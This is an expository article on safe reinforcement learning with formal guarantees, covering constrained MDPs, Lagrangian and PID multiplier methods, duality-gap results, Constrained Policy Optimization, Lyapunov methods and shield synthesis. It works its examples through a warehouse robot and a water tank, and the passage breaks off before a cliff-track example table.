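# Safe reinforcement learning with formal guarantees: constrained training and analytic safety filters

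## What it means for a learned controller to be safe

Reinforcement learning (RL) is a family of machine-learning methods in which a program learns by trial and error how to act. The program takes an action, receives a number called the reward, and adjusts its behaviour to increase the total reward. The introductory notes in *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) explain that the program learns from this reward rather than from labelled examples of the right action. Researchers have used RL to play board games, manage energy systems and control robots.

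Safe reinforcement learning adds limits such as "never touch the obstacle" to reinforcement learning (RL). *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues, 2026) defines its goal as maximising reward while satisfying safety constraints during both training and deployment. The concern dates from at least the 1990s, but most of the work is recent. *Safe Learning in Robotics* (Brunke, Greeff and colleagues, 2021) describes a literature that grew from tens of publications to more than a thousand within a few years. The same paper traces the field to control theory and RL. Control theory uses equations that describe a machine to prove what a controller will do under known conditions. RL learns from data, so it can adapt to situations that nobody has modelled, but it offers few such proofs. Safe RL tries to provide some, either by changing what the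 controller learns or by having a separate layer check the controller's actions.

### States, actions, rewards and policies

Suppose a wheeled robot has to drive across a warehouse to a goal, past a crate in its way. The learner is the "agent", and everything outside it, including the crate and floor, is the "environment". Ten times a second, the robot reads its state (its position, heading and speed, and where the crate is) and picks an action (a motor and steering command). The environment responds with a new state and a reward, which might be small for each metre of progress and large for arrival. The policy is the rule that maps states to actions. It is now usually a neural network, which training adjusts over many runs.

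The standard mathematical description is the Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probabilities of moving from one state to another under each action, a reward function, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. The algorithm searches for the policy with the highest expected value of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where rₜ is the reward t steps from now. With γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps from now is weighted about 37% as much as an immediate one.

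"Markov" means that the state contains everything relevant to what happens next. The robot's position alone is not enough, because a parked robot and one passing the same spot at full speed have different futures. Real sensors may also miss part of the state. The overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) treats the assumption that observations reveal the full state as a simplification, and much of the safety literature adopts it. Brunke and colleagues set aside the problem of estimating the state, and *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) assumes that the agent observes the full state with bounded precision.

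The simplest way to make the robot careful is to subtract a penalty from the reward whenever it hits the crate, but the highest-scoring policy will still risk a collision if the reward gained exceeds the expected penalty. Suppose that cutting the corner close to the crate gains 2 units of reward and leads to a collision one time in ten, and that the penalty is 10. The expected penalty is only 1, so that policy takes the shortcut. A larger penalty would prevent this here, but someone has to find the right size for every task. Krasowski and colleagues add that a hand-written reward can overlook details, which the agent then exploits, and that even a correct reward does not guarantee a safe policy at the end of training. Researchers in safe RL therefore usually state the safety limit separately from the reward and specify how strictly it must hold.

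### Three strengths of guarantee

The literature defines "safe" in several ways. *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning*, by Gu, Yang and colleagues, collects some of them: an agent is safe if it never reaches states that humans have labelled unsafe, if it can always return from any state it visits, or if it acts in accordance with human desires. The definition based on labelled states is best suited to proof, and it has three versions of differing strength.

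A guarantee in expectation bounds an average over runs. Suppose the robot incurs a cost of 1 for every time step in contact with the crate, and the expected total per run must stay within a budget of, for example, 0.1. A policy that brushes the crate for one step in every tenth run uses up this budget exactly, and so does a policy that avoids the crate in 99 runs and grinds against it for ten steps in the hundredth. Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, object to such budgets because they permit rare but catastrophic failures in individual runs.

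Average cost gives some information about the probability of contact. Every run with contact has a cost of at least 1, so a budget of 0.1 means that at most 10% of runs can involve contact. But this bound weakens quickly as the budget grows, and a budget of 25 gives no information because a probability can't exceed 1 anyway. Discounting, which most RL algorithms apply to costs as well as rewards, also weakens the bound. With γ = 0.99, a contact at step 500 adds less than 0.007 to the total, so late collisions barely affect it. *Enforcing Hard Constraints with Soft Barriers* (2022) more generally describes constraints on expected cumulative cost as an indirect and often inadequate way to bound the probability of reaching an unsafe region.

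A guarantee in probability bounds that chance directly, but its strength depends on whether the probability applies to each time step or to the whole run. Brunke and colleagues apply it to each step, so the constraint must hold at every step with probability at least p. If p is 99.9% and a run of the robot lasts 20 seconds, which is 200 steps, the chance of contact somewhere in the run can be as high as 20%. A guarantee of 99% for the whole run is therefore far stronger than one of 99.9% for each step, though it still allows about ten bad runs in a thousand.

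The categorical guarantee is that failure is impossible under the stated model. The term comes from Oh and colleagues, who require that the probability of ever entering a forbidden state from a permitted starting point be exactly zero. For the robot, this means that no outcome possible under the model, however unlikely, ends in contact with the crate.

The stronger claims need stronger premises, so the three do not form a simple ranking from worse to better. Methods that work with expected cost can learn what is unsafe from experience, without an explicit model of the robot or its surroundings, which Krasowski and colleagues consider the main advantage of these methods. A categorical guarantee requires a model that includes every safety-relevant behaviour of the real system. The model can be crude, as long as it errs by including too many behaviours. *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning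 Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (2025) suggests strict constraints where a single violation is catastrophic, as in a car crash, and softer ones where the system can recover, as when a robot briefly exceeds a speed limit.

### Why "not yet in collision" is too weak

All three guarantees refer to states that the robot must avoid. These must include more than the states in which it touches the crate, because a controller that checks only for contact will act too late. Suppose the robot drives straight at the crate at 3 m/s, in an aisle too narrow for steering to help, and can brake at no more than 2 m/s². A vehicle at speed v with braking b needs a distance of v²/(2b) to stop, which here is 9/4 = 2.25 m. At 2 m from the crate, the robot has not touched anything, but no policy can prevent the collision, because even with full braking the robot reaches the crate one second later at 1 m/s.

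*Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (Derajić, 2026) works through the same braking problem in general form and calls such situations "inevitable collision states". They also arise in driving. *ReactBench-AD* (2026) inserts objects into a car's path to test whether AI driving models react to hazards. With a look-ahead time of half a second, 22% of the samples in one of its two test sets and 28% in the other were collisions that braking at up to 8 m/s² could not have avoided.

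The example calls for two sets of states instead of one. The failure set contains the states that the system must not enter: for the robot, those in which it overlaps the crate. The safe set lies outside the failure set and has a further property, that from each of its states some available sequence of actions keeps the system inside the set for ever. Wang, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions*, give this definition, and the name for the further property is controlled invariance. If d is the distance to the crate and the robot is approaching at speed v, the largest safe set consists of the states with

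d ≥ v²/(2b), or with these brakes d ≥ v²/4,

together with all states outside the crate in which the robot stands still or moves away. At 2 m the robot may travel at up to about 2.8 m/s. The states between the two sets, free of contact but doomed, are exactly the inevitable collision states. (A robot that comes to rest just at the crate counts as safe by this formula, which is why designers usually build a margin into d.)

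The inequality gives a test for individual actions. Suppose the robot is 2.4 m from the crate and moving at 3 m/s, which puts it 15 cm inside the safe set. If it holds its speed for another 0.1 s, it will be 2.1 m from the crate and need 2.25 m to stop. If it brakes instead, it will be 2.11 m away, moving at 2.8 m/s, and need only 1.96 m. Holding speed is therefore an unsafe action in a safe state, and the controller has to reject it 2.4 m before any visible failure.

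More than one safe set can satisfy the definition. The states in which the robot stands still, clear of the crate, also form a controlled-invariant set, since a parked robot can stay parked. A controller that kept the robot in that set would be safe but would never reach the goal. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) therefore recommends making the safe set as large as possible. The largest such set is called the "viability kernel". A schoolbook formula gives it for a robot on a line, but for machines with many joints or wheels, and obstacles of irregular shape, finding it or a good approximation is the hard part.

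Terminology varies. Krasowski and colleagues, for instance, use "safe states" for all states that currently meet the specification, which would include the robot at 2 m and 3 m/s. They define a smaller set of provably safe states, each of which has a verified safe action.

Moving obstacles make the definition harder to satisfy. If the crate is replaced by a person walking towards the robot at 1 m/s, the person covers 1.5 m in the 1.5 seconds the robot needs to stop, so the robot must start braking when they are 3.75 m apart to be at rest before they meet. If the person keeps walking, they will still collide unless the robot can back away. The safe set may be empty if the pedestrian is determined enough. Practitioners therefore often weaken the specification to what Krasowski and colleagues call legal or passive safety, under which an unavoidable collision that another party causes does not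 count as the robot's failure. Even a categorical guarantee of this kind can permit collisions, so it matters what the designers include in the failure set.

### Safety during training and safety at deployment

Deployment begins when the finished policy goes into service. A controller may be safe in deployment but not during training, or the reverse.

Standard RL explores largely at random and has to carry out bad actions many times before it learns to avoid them. If training takes 10,000 runs and an average of 3% end at the crate, the robot collides 300 times before it is deployed. These collisions are harmless in a simulator, but on a physical machine they damage hardware and may injure people, so Brunke and colleagues want guarantees during learning as well as for the final policy. Methods that treat the limit as part of the learning objective generally cannot give these guarantees. Krasowski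 and colleagues observe that such methods can be unsafe during training, especially early on, and usually settle on a safer policy only after enough steps. An engineer can also train without any protection in simulation and verify the finished policy afterwards, which may establish safety at deployment but not during training.

In the reverse case, a protective layer guards the robot during training and someone removes it afterward. Because the layer brakes whenever the robot comes too close to the crate, the policy may never learn to brake; it can propose full speed every time and still collect its reward. Oh and colleagues' guarantee applies to the policy and layer together, and they deploy the policy with the same layer it trained with.

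Deployment adds another difficulty because conditions change. A policy trained with tall crates on dry concrete may encounter a low pallet on a wet floor, and learned policies often perform poorly in states missing from their training.

A constraint can enter at three places:

- The training objective can contain it, as in a constrained Markov decision process (CMDP), where the algorithm maximises expected reward while keeping expected cost within a budget.
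- Engineers can restrict the actions allowed during training, for example with a shield, a check that formal verification methods compute on a finite model of the task.
- A layer added afterwards can check each action that the finished policy proposes and alter the unsafe ones, for example by means of a control barrier function, which limits how fast the system may approach the edge of the safe set.

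The layer added afterwards is attractive in practice because, as *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (2026) points out, it is independent of the policy. A designer can also address safety in more than one of these places. The review of Lyapunov and barrier functions recommends combining a strict filter during execution with a softer incentive for safety in the training signal.

### What each kind of evidence can show

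Claims about safe controllers rest on proofs, simulations, experiments with physical robots, and records of systems in service.

A proof covers every state and disturbance in the model, including combinations that no test would find, but its guarantee can fail if the model is wrong. Brunke and colleagues state that safety guarantees can only come from the assumptions built into the problem formulation. For the robot, the most important assumption is that it can brake at 2 m/s². On a wet floor that allows only 1.5 m/s², it needs 3 m to stop from 3 m/s. If it starts braking at that speed 2.5 m from the crate, it is inside the computed safe set but hits the crate at about 1.2 m/s, even though the proof contains no error.

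Simulation lets researchers run a controller thousands of times, including crashes, and compare methods under identical conditions. Most of the evidence in this field comes from simulation, and Gu and colleagues remark that most applications of RL are merely simulations. A simulation measures behaviour under the simulator's physics, and how well results transfer to real machines was still a separate research question when Brunke and colleagues surveyed the field. If the simulator and the safety layer use the same equations, zero collisions shows that the programmers implemented the method correctly, but not whether the equations are right.

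Experiments on robots include real friction, delays and sensor noise, and one collision can refute the claim that a model covers the real system. Collision-free runs are weaker evidence because there are few of them. After 30 independent runs without a collision, the true collision rate could still be nearly 10% per run at the usual 95% confidence level. Lowering that bound to 0.1% takes about 3,000 collision-free runs, and the bound applies only to the conditions the experimenters chose.

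An operating record, the log of a system in everyday use, can reach such numbers and includes situations that nobody scripted. It can reveal failures the designers did not foresee and needless interventions that annoy the operators. However, it rarely shows what would have happened without the safety layer, since the same encounter does not occur twice, and it depends on someone having recorded the failures and near misses. It is also evidence mainly about the conditions in which the system was used. If a fleet of robots has never hit a crate at 1 m/s on dry floors, that is very little evidence that it would avoid crates at 3 m/s on wet ones.

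## Proofs about training under a cost budget

Most constrained training starts from the constrained Markov decision process (CMDP), whose theory Eitan Altman set out in a 1999 book. Every step has a cost c(s, a), such as the warehouse robot's charge of 1 for touching the crate, as well as a reward r(s, a). Each policy π then has two expected totals,

J(π) = E[Σ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ)] and J_C(π) = E[Σ γᵗ c(sₜ, aₜ)],

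and the task is to maximise J(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ d, where d is the budget. There can be several costs, each with its own budget. A policy is feasible if it keeps to all of them.

In experiments, researchers often drop the discount and set the budget per episode, a run of fixed length. Suppose each episode has 1,000 steps and the budget is 25 unsafe steps. Only the average counts, so a robot meets the budget even if it spends all of one episode in forty pressed against the crate and never touches it in the others (1,000/40 = 25). If that policy earns slightly more reward than one that brushes the crate for 25 steps in every episode, it is the better solution to the CMDP.

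### Why the best policy may have to randomise

In an ordinary MDP with finitely many states and actions, there is an optimal policy that always picks the same action in a given state. With a cost budget, the optimal policy may have to randomise. Suppose a robot chooses once between going fast, which has a reward of 1 and a cost of 1, and going slow, which has a reward and cost of 0. If the expected cost can be at most 0.5, always going fast exceeds the budget and always going slow earns nothing. The best policy goes fast with probability 0.5, which gives an expected reward and cost of 0.5. Kushwaha and colleagues, who summarise Altman's results, connect such randomised optima with tasks that have several constraints, but this example shows that a single constraint can make randomisation necessary.

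When the model is known and small, linear programming finds the optimum exactly. The unknowns are x(s, a), the share of discounted time that the robot spends in state s taking action a. Expected reward and expected cost are both weighted sums of these shares, so the objective and the budget are linear. The only other conditions are that no share is negative and that the time spent in each state matches its starting probability plus the arrivals from other states. The resulting policy chooses each action in state s with probability proportional to x(s, a).

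The linear program is hard to solve for large problems. According to *A Lyapunov-based Approach to Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Chow, Nachum and colleagues, 2018), the computation required grows with the cube of the number of states times the cube of the number of actions. The paper's test problem, a 25 × 25 grid with four moves, has 2,500 state-action pairs, whose cube is about 16 billion. A machine described by six continuous quantities, each divided into 100 levels, has a trillion states. The method also needs the transition probabilities, which are usually unknown in RL.

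### A penalty that adjusts itself

A fixed penalty needs no model, but the right size is hard to find. In *Constrained Policy Optimization*, Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017) trained a simulated four-legged robot to run in a wide circle while staying inside a narrower safe zone. With a penalty coefficient of 1, the robot collected reward but incurred massive costs, and with a coefficient of 5, it avoided the costs but never learned to earn any reward.

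Lagrangian methods adjust the coefficient during training. Write λ ≥ 0 for the coefficient, called the multiplier, and define

L(π, λ) = J(π) − λ(J_C(π) − d).

For fixed λ the term λd is constant, so maximising L is an ordinary RL problem with reward r − λc. Call its maximum value g(λ). A feasible policy has J_C ≤ d, which makes L at least as large as J, so g(λ) can never be smaller than the best reward within the budget. Every λ therefore gives an upper bound on that reward, and the natural choice is the λ with the lowest bound. The slope of g at λ is d − J_C, where J_C is the cost of the policy that is best at that λ. Moving downhill with step size η gives the update

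λ ← max(0, λ + η(J_C − d)).

The multiplier λ rises while the policy's cost is over budget and falls while it is under. In practice, the algorithm alternates between improving the policy slightly at the current λ and updating λ.

Suppose the cost is 65, the budget is 25, η = 0.05 and λ starts at 0. One update raises λ by 0.05 × 40 = 2. If holding the cost at 25 requires λ = 3, λ is still too low, and the robot keeps violating the budget. Suppose the cost exceeds the budget by 30, 20, 10 and 0 over the next four updates. λ then goes from 2 to 3.5, 4.5, 5 and 5. It peaks when the cost meets the budget, and by then it is 2 too high. To bring λ back to 3, the cost has to stay below budget by a total of 40 over later updates, and the policy gives up reward in the meantime. The cost is still below budget when λ reaches 3, so λ keeps falling and the violations return.

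Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, recognised this oscillation as a familiar fault in control engineering. The multiplier update adds up past errors, which engineers call integral control. When poorly tuned, an integral controller oscillates, with its correction a quarter of a cycle behind the error. In continuous time, the policy parameters obey the equation of a damped mass on a spring, and the damping may be too weak. Convergence proofs for the method don't remove the problem. They typically rely on the multiplier changing more slowly than the policy, so training can pass through many unsafe policies before the penalty takes full effect.

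Their remedy is the PID controller, a standard industrial design with proportional, integral and derivative terms. With Δ = J_C − d for the current excess, the multiplier becomes

λ = max(0, K_P Δ + K_I I + K_D ∂),

where I is the running sum of the excesses (never below zero), ∂ is the latest rise in cost (zero if the cost fell), and the three K are tuning constants. With K_I = K_P = 0.05, the first update in the example gives a multiplier of 4 instead of 2. Once the cost is 10 below budget, the proportional term takes 0.5 off the multiplier immediately, on top of the slow decline of the sum. In the spring equation this term adds damping and can never subtract it. The derivative term raises the price as soon as the cost starts to climb, even if it is still within budget.

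In simulation, the correction damped most of the swings. A much larger K_I without the correction also suppressed them, but the penalty jumped between extremes and the robot earned less reward. Stooke and colleagues left a rigorous analysis to future work, and they didn't prove that any policy produced during training stays within budget.

### When the right price exists

The Lagrangian method could fail for a more basic reason: the upper bound g(λ) might stay above the best feasible reward for every λ. No penalty would then reproduce the constrained problem. The difference between the lowest upper bound and the best feasible reward is called the duality gap. The standard result that this gap is zero for well-behaved convex problems doesn't apply here, because expected reward isn't a concave function of the policy.

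Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019), in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap*, proved that the gap is still zero. Their theorem needs bounded rewards and costs, and a policy that stays strictly under every budget (Slater's condition). The proof uses the time shares x(s, a) from the linear program. If we average the time shares of any two policies, some third policy has exactly these averaged shares, and therefore the average reward and average cost of the two. The achievable combinations of cost and reward thus form a convex set when plotted as points, although the policies behind them are related in a complicated way. The best reward is then a concave function of the budget, and the right λ is its slope at d. In the fast-or-slow example, the best reward equals the budget for budgets up to 1, so the slope and the right λ are both 1.

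*State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2021) concludes that constrained RL is no harder than ordinary RL, apart from the relatively simple task of finding the multipliers. This seems too optimistic given the same example. At λ = 1, going fast is worth 1 − 1 = 0, the same as going slow, so every policy is optimal for the penalised reward, including the one that always goes fast and spends twice the budget. At λ = 0.99, always going fast is the only optimum, even though the bound g is 0.505, which is almost exact. An algorithm can therefore get the value right and still have an infeasible policy. The convergence theorem of Paternain and colleagues shows that this value, g, comes close to the optimum after a bounded number of multiplier updates. Getting a feasible policy may require mixing the policies found during those updates.

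The theorem has other limits, several of which Paternain and colleagues state themselves. It covers all possible randomised policies. If the robot may use only deterministic ones, the best feasible reward in the example is 0 while the lowest bound is still 0.5, so the gap is 0.5. For neural networks they prove that the gap is at most

(B₀ + ‖λ‖B) · e/(1 − γ),

where e is the error with which the network can imitate an arbitrary policy, B₀ and B bound the reward and the constrained quantities, and ‖λ‖ is the sum of the multipliers for a slightly tighter budget. With γ = 0.99, a 1% imitation error and both bounds equal to 1, the gap can reach 1 + ‖λ‖ on a scale where the largest possible return is 100. That is small if λ is small. However, they also point out that most networks in use output only the mean of a distribution, and sometimes its variance, so they can't imitate arbitrary policies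 in the first place.

Their convergence result also assumes that the RL algorithm gets close to the best policy for every λ, which nobody can guarantee for a large network. They tested the theory on a grid with two bridges, where the agent had to avoid the unsafe bridge with 99% probability. When an exact shortest-path search found the best policy for each λ, the gap effectively vanished. With single gradient steps, it shrank more slowly. With very coarse policies, it stayed large and the agent didn't learn the task.

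Uncertainty about the model can also reopen the duality gap. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) gives an example in which a transition probability may lie anywhere in an interval and the policy must meet the budget in the worst case. The gap is positive in this example and disappears when the interval shrinks to a single value. This matters for safety because designers who worry about a wet floor want this kind of worst-case constraint.

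If costs are never negative, a budget of zero requires that failure have probability zero, so the guarantee would hold with probability one rather than only in expectation. But then no policy can have an expected cost strictly below the budget, so Slater's condition fails and the theorem no longer applies. Because J_C − d can't be negative, the multiplier update also raises λ after every violation and never lowers it.

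### Constrained Policy Optimization

A Lagrangian method may eventually reach a feasible policy. Achiam and colleagues designed Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO) to keep every policy during training feasible, or nearly so. At each update, CPO searches for the policy with the highest reward among those that satisfy the budget and lie close to the current policy π. But the expected cost of a new policy π′ is unknown until the robot has run it, and by then any damage has happened.

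The derivation starts from the cost advantage A_C(s, a), which is the extra expected cost of taking action a once in state s and then returning to π, compared with following π throughout. An exact identity links the costs of the two policies:

J_C(π′) − J_C(π) = (1/(1 − γ)) · E[A_C(s, a)],

with actions drawn from π′ and states from those that π′ visits. The algorithm can estimate A_C from the data it has, but these data cover the states that π visits. CPO therefore averages over the states of π instead. This substitute, or surrogate, is accurate for very small changes, because a slightly different policy visits nearly the same states.

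For larger changes Achiam and colleagues bound the error. Let ε be the largest absolute value, over all states, of the expected cost advantage of the new policy's actions. Let D_TV be the total variation distance between the two policies in a state, which is half the summed difference of their action probabilities. The true cost then exceeds the surrogate prediction by at most

(2γε/(1 − γ)²) · (average D_TV).

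Algorithms of this type control a different measure of distance, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. By a standard inequality, the average D_TV is at most the square root of half the average KL divergence. If the update keeps the average KL divergence below δ, the error is at most (2γε/(1 − γ)²)·√(δ/2), which simplifies to √(2δ)γε/(1 − γ)². CPO requires that the surrogate prediction stay within d, so the new policy satisfies

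J_C ≤ d + √(2δ)γε/(1 − γ)².

The region of policies with a KL divergence below δ is called the trust region.

With γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.01, the last term is 0.1414 × 0.99 × 10,000 × ε, or about 1,400ε. If an unsafe step costs 1, the discounted cost can't exceed 1/(1 − γ) = 100 under any policy, so the bound gives no information once ε is above about 0.07. If the new policy is one percentage point more likely to get stuck against the crate permanently in even one state, ε is about 1 and the slack is about 1,400, which is 14 times the maximum possible cost. Reducing the slack to 1 at the same ε would require a δ of about 5 billionths. This is a worst-case figure, and ε shrinks as the policies move closer together, so actual costs can be far lower, but an engineer couldn't use the bound to certify a budget of 25.

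Achiam and colleagues also describe a stronger version, in which the update subtracts the error term from the reward and adds it to the predicted cost. Every new policy is then at least as good as the last and stays within budget, provided that the first policy was feasible. They didn't use this version because the steps become too small when γ is close to 1. *Absolute State-wise Constrained Policy Optimization* (2024), a later variant that aims for constraints that hold in each state with high probability, replaces its theoretical coefficients with a trust region for the same reason. *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) also builds on the surrogates and trust region of CPO, so the trade-off between proof and step size remains in recent work.

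The working algorithm departs from the bounded version in several further ways:

- It replaces the reward and cost surrogates with straight lines and the KL divergence with a quadratic, which is accurate only for small steps.
- It estimates all the gradients and the current cost from a finite batch of runs. If one unsafe episode in forty accounts for the whole cost, a batch of 20 episodes has a 60% chance of containing none, and the policy will look perfectly safe.
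- It solves the resulting equations approximately, since inverting the matrix of the quadratic is too expensive for a large network.
- It then shortens the step until the constraints hold, but it checks only the sampled estimates of the surrogates.

CPO's bound also doesn't apply when no policy in the trust region is predicted to meet the budget, because it assumes that the constrained update has a solution. This is likely at the start of training, when a random policy may have a cost of 65 against a budget of 25. In this case, CPO takes a recovery step that ignores the reward and lowers the cost as fast as the trust region allows.

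Achiam and colleagues knew that the approximations could cause violations, so they added to the cost a learned model's estimate of the probability that the robot would soon enter an unsafe state. In their simulations this extra term nearly cancelled the errors, though no theorem guarantees that it will.

Unlike a Lagrangian method, CPO computes its multiplier from scratch at every update, so it has no accumulated sum that can overshoot. *GUARD* (Zhao, Sun and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark of safe RL algorithms, describes several alternatives and their guarantees. Projection-based CPO takes an unrestricted step towards higher reward, then moves back to the nearest policy within the budget. Like CPO, it has an upper bound on violations. The Lagrangian version of the same trust-region algorithm has no such bound, and neither does interior-point policy optimisation, which adds a term log(d −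 J_C)/t to the reward, where t is a tuning constant. This term falls to minus infinity as J_C approaches the budget d, so the method works only from a policy that is already feasible. Stooke and colleagues note that a randomly initialised policy may not be.

### Splitting the budget among the states

CPO checks one total for the whole run. Chow and colleagues instead divide the budget into a separate limit for each state, using a Lyapunov function. In control theory such a function resembles stored energy that a system keeps losing. Here L(x) is better thought of as the allowance that remains when the robot is in state x. It has to satisfy

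L(x₀) ≤ d and c(x) + E[L(x′)] ≤ L(x) for every state x,

where x₀ is the starting state and x′ the next state. In words, the cost now plus the expected allowance afterwards must not exceed the current allowance. If a policy obeys this in every state, adding up the inequalities along a run shows that its total expected cost is at most L(x₀), and so within the budget.

The method constructs L from a feasible baseline policy. Suppose the budget is 5 and the baseline has an expected cost of 2 and an average run of 60 steps. The unused 3 units allow an extra 0.05 per step. One valid choice of L(x) is the baseline's expected remaining cost plus 0.05 times its expected remaining steps, which gives 2 + 3 = 5 at the start. In each state, the new policy may use any mix of actions whose expected remaining allowance is at most 0.05 above the baseline's. This condition is linear in the action probabilities,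 so a small linear program per state finds the best mix. The new policy then becomes the baseline, and the procedure repeats.

Chow and colleagues prove that if the first policy is feasible then every later one is too, and that performance never gets worse from one policy to the next. During training, this is a stronger guarantee than the CPO bound because it has no slack. It requires a finite set of states, exact values for the expected costs (which in the pure form of the algorithm means knowing the transition probabilities) and a feasible initial policy. They suggest starting from the policy that minimises the cost, but a learner that doesn't yet know what is dangerous can't compute it. Their proof that the method can reach the optimum also requires a baseline close to the optimal policy, and they concede that this is hard to verify.

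With neural networks, the guarantee depends on keeping errors small in the estimated costs and in the network that imitates the computed action probabilities. *Lyapunov-based Safe Policy Optimization for Continuous Control* (2019) extends the approach to continuous actions such as motor torques, to which the original algorithms didn't carry over easily. Huh and Yang (2020), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Probabilistic Reachability and Safety Specifications*, apply the Lyapunov idea to the probability of staying safe instead of an expected cost. Their safe set grows with each round and converges. For high-dimensional systems, however, they use a Lagrangian relaxation, which doesn't guarantee that intermediate policies are safe.

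### Constraints on every step

Under all of these budgets, many clean runs can still offset a terrible one in the average, and this happens in practice. *Saute RL* (2022) reports a simulated car task in which CPO's mean cost during training was 16.75, while the costliest tenth of episodes had costs of 53 or more. The paper's method augments the state so that the budget should hold in almost every run. Other researchers drop the budget and require safety at each step.

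Yang, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *Feasible Policy Iteration for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, write the limit as h(x) ≤ 0, to hold at every time step for ever. Each policy has a feasible region, the set of starting states from which it never violates the limit. The largest region that any policy can have is the viability kernel of the braking example. To find these regions, the algorithm computes a function such as

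F(x) = γᴺ,

where N is the number of steps until the first violation. A robot at 2 m and 3 m/s, braking as hard as it can, hits the crate ten steps later, so with γ = 0.99 its F is about 0.90. From a state where the policy never fails, N is infinite and F is 0. The learner doesn't have to wait for ever to find this out, because F in one state equals γ times F in the next, unless the limit is already broken, in which case F is 1. Repeated substitution from any starting guess converges to the right values.

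The algorithm then updates the policy to maximise reward inside the feasible region and to minimise F outside it, which postpones the first violation and, where possible, removes it. Yang and colleagues prove that the region never shrinks, that the reward obtainable inside it never falls, and that both converge to their optima at a geometric rate. They present this as a way to address a weakness of CPO, which requires full safety even from an untrained policy and stops learning the task until the policy is fully safe.

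The proof requires a finite, deterministic model, in which each action has exactly one known outcome, so it doesn't cover a wheel that sometimes slips. Under that model, the final policy is guaranteed to avoid violations from every state where that is possible. The reported experiments had no violations on small problems. On larger problems, where networks replace the exact functions, there were fewer violations than with other methods.

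A less demanding approach keeps the Lagrangian method but gives every state its own multiplier, which a second network learns. Zhao and colleagues include one such algorithm, feasible actor-critic, and note that it has no theoretical guarantee of satisfying the constraint.

### Zero violation in small problems

Theorists who study finite CMDPs often measure safety by the total violation over training, and the result depends on how they add it up. One way is to sum J_C − d over all policies tried, which lets policies under budget offset those over it. In the fast-or-slow example, a Lagrangian method ends up switching between always fast (0.5 over budget) and always slow (0.5 under). After 1,000 updates the sum is close to zero, although half of the policies had a cost of twice the budget. The other way is to count only the excesses by summing max(0, J_C − d), which gives a total of about 250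 that keeps growing. Only this second sum reflects what happens to a robot that trains in the real world, and Stooke and colleagues use it to score their experiments.

*Achieving Zero Constraint Violation for Constrained Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Approach* (2021) removes the violation of a Lagrangian-type method by training against a slightly tighter budget. If learning errors can raise the cost by at most 2 units, a target of 23 keeps the result within the budget of 25. The proof bounds the violation for an average of the visit patterns found during learning, so the guarantee of zero violation applies to the resulting policy, and violations can still occur during training. The tightening also requires at least one policy whose cost is below the budget by some margin φ. The proof allows for multipliers of up to 2/φ, a limit that becomes very large when hardly any policy is safe.

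The Lyapunov method of Chow and colleagues also has zero violation in the non-cancelling sense, because each of its policies is feasible. This requires a feasible starting policy and exact knowledge of the costs. That is a lot to know in advance, and an engineer with an accurate model and a trusted safe policy could also use them to build a safety filter.

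## Proofs about shields on finite models

A shield is a filter of this kind that engineers compute in advance from a model with finitely many states. For each state, it lists the actions after which the system can still avoid failure, whatever the environment does. *Shield Synthesis* (2015) developed the idea for reactive systems such as hardware designs, and *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) adapted it to RL. The guarantee is absolute, and it holds from the first step of training because the lists don't depend on what the policy has learned.

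### From a written rule to a game

The method needs a specification and an abstraction. The specification is a rule in linear temporal logic (LTL), which adds operators about time to the usual "and", "or" and "not". X means "at the next step" and G means "at every step from now on", so the warehouse robot's rule is G(not contact).

Alshiekh and colleagues work through a richer example, a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres. The tank must never run dry or overflow, and to limit wear, the inlet valve must keep each setting for at least three seconds. With one step per second, part of the specification reads

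G(level > 0) ∧ G(level < 100) ∧ G((open ∧ X close) → (XX close ∧ XXX close)).

Under the last clause, a valve that is open now and closed at the next step must stay closed for two more steps. A matching clause covers opening.

Shields normally enforce only safety properties, which are rules whose violation can be detected after finitely many steps. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Koenighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2024) classifies "reach the target within 30 minutes" as a safety property. "Reach the target eventually" is not a safety property, because a robot that hasn't arrived yet might still do so later.

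The abstraction is a finite model of whatever matters to the rule. In the tank's abstraction, an open valve lets in 1 to 2 litres per second, and 0 to 1 litre per second flows out. The model contains no probabilities and leaves out the heater's energy use, which the policy has to learn to minimise. Like any model behind a categorical guarantee, it may include behaviour that the real system never shows, but it must include everything relevant to the rule that the real system can do.

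Software then converts the specification into an automaton, a small state machine that tracks details such as how long the valve has been closed, and combines it with the abstraction to form a game. The game for the tank has 602 states. At each turn, the environment picks any observation that the abstraction permits, and the system then picks an action. The system loses if play ever violates the specification.

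Solving the tank game gives two limits that the engineer does not write into the specification. The valve must not open when the tank holds more than 93 litres, because three seconds of inflow at 2 litres per second add 6 litres and the highest permitted level is 99. An open valve must also stay open until the tank holds 4 litres, because three seconds without inflow can drain 3 litres.

### The fixed-point algorithm

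To solve such a game, the algorithm starts with all states outside the failure set. It removes every state in which each available action could lead out of the current set, and repeats this until a full pass removes nothing. The remaining states form the largest safe set of the model, which game theorists call the winning region. Koenighofer and colleagues describe the same computation in reverse, growing the set of dangerous states backwards from the failures, and note that its running time is linear in the size of the game graph.

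Suppose a robot moves on a track of six cells, numbered 0 to 5, where cell 0 is a cliff and cell 5 ends at a wall. It can go left (towards the cliff), stay or go right. After each action, the wind may push it one cell left. Cell 1 is icy, so going right from there has no effect. The table shows the cell where each action can end, without and with wind.

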